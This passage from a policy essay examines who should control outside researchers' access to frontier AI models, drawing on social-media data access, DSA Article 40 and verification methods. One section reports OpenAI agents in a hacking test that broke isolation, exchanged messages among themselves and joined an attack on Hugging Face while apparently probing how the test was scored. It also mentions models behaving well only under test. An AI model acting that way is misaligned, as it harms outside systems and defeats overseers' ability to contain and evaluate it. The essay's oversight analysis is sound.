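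The general idea has wider support than these particular levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more narrowly, as a call for data controls that researchers made at a conference. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), presents the access restrictions as an expansion of that call and asks governments to reassess them regularly. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because restricting a dataset in one country offers little protection if a laboratory elsewhere publishes an equivalent.

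## Who controls access when the data holder is the one being studied

ONS loses little when an economist finds that apprentices are badly paid. If she finds a mistake in one of its surveys, the office may be embarrassed, but it can correct the survey. The US Census Bureau even counts documenting such errors as a benefit that can justify access. An AI developer has more to lose. If the university researcher shows that its model behaves well only when it recognises a test, customers may leave, regulators may intervene, and people harmed by the model may cite her paper in court.

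Government departments can dislike studies of their own policies, and Desai and colleagues counted research critical of the data owner among their difficult cases. Such cases are exceptions for a statistical agency, but most outside safety research on a closed model concerns the developer's own product. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warn that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly if doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

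### What a gatekeeper can do

A developer that runs its own access programme can influence research in at least five ways without falsifying anything.

AI developers choose which outside researchers get access to their models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed the programmes of six developers. OpenAI had acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely. The report also cites earlier research in which outsiders had the strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped them get access.

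A developer's control over access influences which questions researchers study. OpenAI and Cohere both listed the research areas that interested them most, which gives a researcher who needs free access a reason to propose something from the list. Developers also asked applicants for a research plan. This is a sensible way to screen out misuse, but it also shows the company which studies might hurt it.

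The AI developer supplies the model being studied, so the researcher could receive a version that differs slightly from the one customers use, perhaps because an engineer changed a safety filter that week.

The developer checks the outputs. Its staff may be the only people who know whether a result reveals a trade secret, so an outsider would find it hard to dispute their decision to remove the result.

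Finally, the developer can delay publication. If it spends nine months reviewing a paper, it may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears, and can then say the findings are out of date.

### Social media as a test

Social media companies have faced the same conflict longer than AI developers have. Researchers want to know whether the platforms spread false stories or harm teenagers, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

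Social Science One, founded in 2018 by the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, tried to take some of these powers away from Facebook. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the papers. Facebook took until February 2020 to release the main dataset, which described how people had viewed and shared web links. Facebook had added noise to the figures to provide differential privacy.

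The dataset was also wrong. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that its figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then told researchers that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not estimate. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

An omission like this can change a finding as well as shrink the sample. Suppose false stories make up 10% of the links clicked by people with clear political leanings and 2% of those clicked by everyone else. If the two groups click equally often, the true share is 6%, but a researcher with data on only the first group would report 10%. Researchers could not discover the omission by inspecting individual users, because the privacy protections hid them. Giglietto found it because he had a second source to compare with the data.

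Academics had chosen the projects, and Facebook could not block their papers, but neither arrangement protected them from faulty data.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now offers the Meta Content Library, which holds public posts from Facebook and Instagram. A data archive at the University of Michigan reviews applications for access. Approved researchers can analyse the posts in Meta's own secure environment or in one run by the archive. This is close to an ordinary TRE with an outside body deciding who gets access, although Meta still decides what the library contains.

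A company can also withdraw access it offers voluntarily. X, formerly Twitter, ended its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Meta has agreed to new protections for American teenagers, subject to a court's approval, but as Boutopoulou (2026) points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, outsiders will need data from the company to find out whether those protections work.

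### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", such as illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children. The rule applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers who want data that is already public apply to the platform itself, so the company decides who gets access. This has worked badly at X. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The access X did offer was equivalent to a subscription that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120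 million, including €40 million for failures in researchers' access.

The decision also clarified what the law requires. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay and rejected X's demand that researchers prove they could use the data only to study systemic risks. The Commission also confirmed that eligible researchers may collect public posts automatically without the platform's permission, which lets them check the data a platform supplies.

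For data that is not public, a national regulator decides. The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules made under the main law, which it adopted in July 2025. Applications opened on 29 October. European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe how it works:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
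2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve her. It has 80 working days, or about four months, but can take longer if it explains why. Ireland's regulator handles most of the large platforms.
3. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how she will receive it. Sensitive data can stay in a secure environment run by the platform or by somebody else.
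4. The platform supplies the data or asks for changes, for example because the data does not exist. Commercial sensitivity can justify tighter security but is not an automatic ground for refusal. The platform can ask for mediation, but the regulator keeps the final decision.

The platform also can't restrict the software she uses unless the regulator's conditions allow it. That rule could have prevented some of the dispute in the copyright case, where the newspapers complained that OpenAI would not install their tools.

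The procedure takes the choice of researchers away from the company and limits its control over the questions, but it has yet to produce much research. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September they had still approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications.

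Some of this delay is probably because the system is new. But Weller's talk also described regulators as major gatekeepers themselves, who question applicants over several rounds before considering approval. A researcher comparing three platforms needs three applications and has to guess what data each company holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guidance, adds that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

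Article 40 will soon apply to an AI product. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and could otherwise be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU.

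A researcher might therefore be able to request records of which news sites ChatGPT recommends before an election. It is much less clear that she could obtain the model's activations. The procedure was designed for platforms' data, and OpenAI could argue that a model's internal workings are not data about its search service, or that access would endanger its security. A regulator, and possibly then a court, would have to decide.

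### How a researcher knows the material is genuine

The Five Safes help a data holder decide whether to trust a researcher, but none of the five covers whether the researcher can trust the data holder. This gap matters less when the data holder is an agency with no stake in the findings, but the users missing from the data Facebook gave researchers show how serious it can be.

A different framework does cover it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, start from rules about who should learn what, when they should learn it and what they may do with it. They call a system that enforces such rules "structured transparency", and divide it into five parts:

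- **Input privacy:** people can process information without seeing it.
- **Output privacy:** people who receive a result can't work backwards to the information behind it.
- **Input verification:** people can check that the information came from a source they trust, or has some other property they care about.
- **Output verification:** people can check that the agreed calculation really took place.
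- **Flow governance:** everyone with a legitimate interest has a guarantee about how the information will be used and who can change the rules.

The two privacy parts overlap with safe settings and safe outputs, while the two verification parts protect the researcher. Trask and colleagues note that privacy and verification usually conflict, because the easiest way to check something is to look at it. For example, someone who checks a driving licence to confirm a customer's age also sees the customer's address. Cryptography can reduce the conflict by letting someone prove one fact without revealing the rest.

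For a model, input verification could begin with a digital fingerprint, like the ones that the secure enclaves used for software:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the weights it has put on sale and deposits it with a third party before any researcher applies.
2. When the researcher's session begins, the secure environment calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded.
3. She compares the two. If even one weight has changed, they will almost certainly differ.

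A match shows that the developer has not swapped the file since depositing it, but not that the deposited file is the model customers use. To test that, the researcher could send the same prompts to the research copy and the public service. If the two would answer 1% of prompts differently, 300 random prompts would give her about a 95% chance of finding at least one difference, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. She would need settings that stop the model from choosing its words at random, and she would have to allow for filters that exist only in the public service. As a simpler precaution, Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that anyone testing the safety of a product already on sale use the ordinary commercial version, though that does not help a researcher who needs the activations.

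Proving that a dataset is complete is harder. Facebook could have put a valid signature on its faulty file. Trask told the US Senate that researchers could get answers about a company's internal AI system without seeing the system or its data, and could verify those answers cryptographically. The method can prove that the agreed code ran on certain files, but someone still has to establish that the company provided all the relevant ones.

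The best check is often a second source of data that the company doesn't control. Suppose volunteers donate copies of posts that a platform showed them, and a researcher looks for 59 of these posts in the official dataset. If the platform has left out 5% of posts at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if it has left out only posts that its staff flagged as harmful, her volunteers may not have seen any of them.

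Such comparisons have found large gaps. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which research tools omitted about half the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. The platforms need not be hiding anything, since the tools exclude some kinds of content by design, but a researcher who did not know about the gaps could still draw the wrong conclusion.

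Outsiders have fewer independent sources against which to check AI training data. A newspaper can check whether its own articles are in the files it receives, but nobody outside the developer has a full list of what should be there. Testimony from the engineers who assembled the data would help, as would an auditor with access to the developer's storage, but both require legal powers or the developer's cooperation.

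### Four possible gatekeepers for AI

Somebody has to decide which outsiders may study a frontier model. There are four main candidates, and each has its own interests:

| Gatekeeper | Main advantage | Power over the developer | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model and can act quickly | Already controls the model | The research is about its own product |
| A government institute | Can handle secret information | Depends on the law or a voluntary agreement | Has its own priorities and needs developers' goodwill |
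| An independent body | Can judge a study on its merits | None without a law or a contract | Depends on whoever funds it |
| Embedded evaluators | See the company's work as it happens | Depends on their contract | Work every day alongside the people they assess |

A developer has legitimate reasons to want the final say over access. It knows which details would help a thief, and it suffers much of the harm if a researcher leaks them. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators lack the information to do their work well. But a developer can also cite security to refuse a request that would embarrass it without creating a security risk.

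Government institutes have made progress in getting access. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen reported that the UK institute could not get the access to unreleased models that companies had promised. Hurel and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025 it had assessed 30 models in two years. But a government can change what its institute studies. In 2025 the US government refocused its own institute on national security, including the risks from rival countries' AI systems. A university researcher who wants to know whether chatbots give poor tenants bad legal advice may find that neither institute considers the question a priority.

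Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independent body that would select and vet researchers, distribute free access and authorise work in a secure environment. The body could be part of an existing public organisation or funded by the industry. They also describe a milder version, suggested by researchers at Stanford University, in which a review board would recommend projects and developers would decide. Developers are more likely to accept this version, but they could still reject the same studies. To do so they would have to overrule an expert recommendation, which would be embarrassing if the board published it. Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that a law may be necessary, with Article 40 as a model.

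The newest option is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see a problem during training, months before a university researcher could apply to study the finished model. Their independence will depend on who selects and pays them, whether the company can remove them, and what they may publish without its consent. Their job would also differ from that of academics, who choose their own questions.

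An investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what an outside group can see. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and published its "Brief independent investigation" in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

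To establish this, METR needed records of what the agents had written to one another, and prompting a public chatbot would not have been enough. OpenAI was the obvious source for most of those records. Input verification matters here too, because an investigator can't easily tell whether a company has handed over every log. Outsiders had some separate evidence because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but a problem that stayed inside the company would have no outside victim to report it.

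### What developers have to allow

The law does not yet give university researchers a general right to study frontier models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess any model that poses systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

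The code also covers research on models after their release. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, publish the criteria for judging applications, and refrain from legal action against people who follow the rules for testing. They can't normally delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These terms limit several of the company's powers as gatekeeper, particularly its power to delay. But the company still selects the evaluators and can decide how many are enough.

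California's AB 1405 addresses the problem by regulating auditors. As drafted in 2025, the bill required people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. This could help the public identify an auditor with a poor record or close ties to a developer, but it would not by itself entitle the auditor to see a model's weights or training data.

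### One gate or several

A single national or international access body could afford good security staff, apply the same rules to everyone and notice if a rejected applicant tried again elsewhere. It would also have great power over what the public learns. If its officials disliked a line of research, or a new government told them to stop approving it, nobody else could grant the researcher access. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access can centralise power over AI and hold back safety research when it is most useful.

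Scattered access has the opposite weakness. Kembery and colleagues point out that one bad decision to release a model creates a risk everywhere. UK Biobank had the same problem on a smaller scale with its downloads.

Having several gatekeepers, any of whom can approve a study, makes it harder to block unwelcome research but easier for a dishonest applicant to get in. Suppose each gatekeeper has a 50% chance of rejecting a sound but unwelcome study and a 2% chance of admitting a dishonest applicant. If three gatekeepers decide independently, only one in eight of the unwelcome studies is rejected by all of them, but a dishonest applicant who tries all three has almost a 6% chance of getting in. That risk may be acceptable if the most a user can take out is a small table of results, but it would be reckless if each gatekeeper could hand over the model's weights.

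This suggests keeping the model in as few places as possible while letting more than one body approve research on it. Harrington and Vermeulen mention one such proposal, in which several organisations would each receive a key to a developer's system, share it with researchers they trusted, and take responsibility for any misuse. The organisations would need to tell one another about rejected applicants, and the developer would have to enforce one export limit across all of them.

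Trask and colleagues suggest using cryptography to divide control of a secure environment. For example, a study could run only if at least two of the developer, a regulator and a research council approved it. The developer alone could then neither approve nor block a study. But if it owned the computers, it could still switch them off, so it would also have to be legally required to keep them running.

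### Which safeguards would help

Having an outside body approve projects prevents the developer from rejecting a researcher because it dislikes her question, but this achieves little if the developer can then withhold the material. In the UK, the accreditation panel can approve a project and the tax authority can still refuse to supply the data. That is tolerable when the tax authority has no stake in the result. Because an AI developer is itself being studied, approval would have to oblige it to supply the material, as a reasoned request does under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

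**Public registers** let outsiders see which questions are approved. The DSA portal publishes an overview of each reasoned request, including later changes, so the public can see whether a platform has had a request narrowed. But only successful applications lead to reasoned requests, so these overviews leave out refusals. The public learned what share of requests X accepted from a Commission investigation, not from X. A register that also listed refusals, with the reason and the time taken, would make a pattern of rejecting critical studies much easier to spot. Applicants might want the register to omit their names or detailed plans so that rivals could not copy a rejected idea.

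Appeals help only if they are quick. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit group Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research before the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the group had lost an earlier case, about elections in Germany, because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. German courts expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two, and a small research group may need that long to find a lawyer. Companies can appeal too. A platform could challenge a reasoned request in Ireland, according to legal commentary published by Mondaq.

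Researchers also need a way to appeal when a developer closes their account, because someone testing whether a model will give dangerous advice can look exactly like someone who wants the advice. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a fast appeal, and describe a system in which researchers would register their plans in advance so that staff could check a suspicious account against them. They also want developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith.

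Publication rights protect results that the developer would prefer to hide. If researchers dispute the developer's request to remove something as a trade secret or a working attack method, a third party should decide. As Social Science One showed, these rights do not protect researchers from faulty data, so the inputs also need to be verified, and the developer should have a duty to correct mistakes it finds later.

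### When the rules do not bind the holder

These safeguards all apply to outsiders who ask for access. A 2025 dispute over American Social Security records showed that the organisation holding the data may not follow similar rules itself.

Early that year, the Social Security Administration opened its records to staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump. The records cover almost everyone with a Social Security number. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. The government argued that the staff needed the records to find fraud and modernise the agency's systems. In March, Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily blocked most of the access, and in April she renewed the restrictions. Her orders let the staff see records without identifying details if they had completed training and background checks. The Supreme Court lifted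 the restrictions in June while the case continued.

In August, Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged that the team had put a copy of the records in a cloud system without independent security oversight. The agency said it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.

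The judge's conditions resembled the rules for outside researchers who use confidential census records. Those rules did not apply to the cost-cutting team, because the government treated its members as agency staff doing agency work.

The same could happen at an AI developer. It might make a university researcher work in a locked system with a 10 MB export limit while hundreds of its own employees could copy the weights or read the personal information in the training data. Controls on outside researchers would protect the model from only a small share of the people able to misuse it. Developers do restrict their own staff, but outsiders can't tell how strictly unless someone independent inspects the internal access logs. The inspector would need the power to see logs the company hadn't chosen to share, and employees like Borges would need legal protection when they report what is missing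 from the logs.
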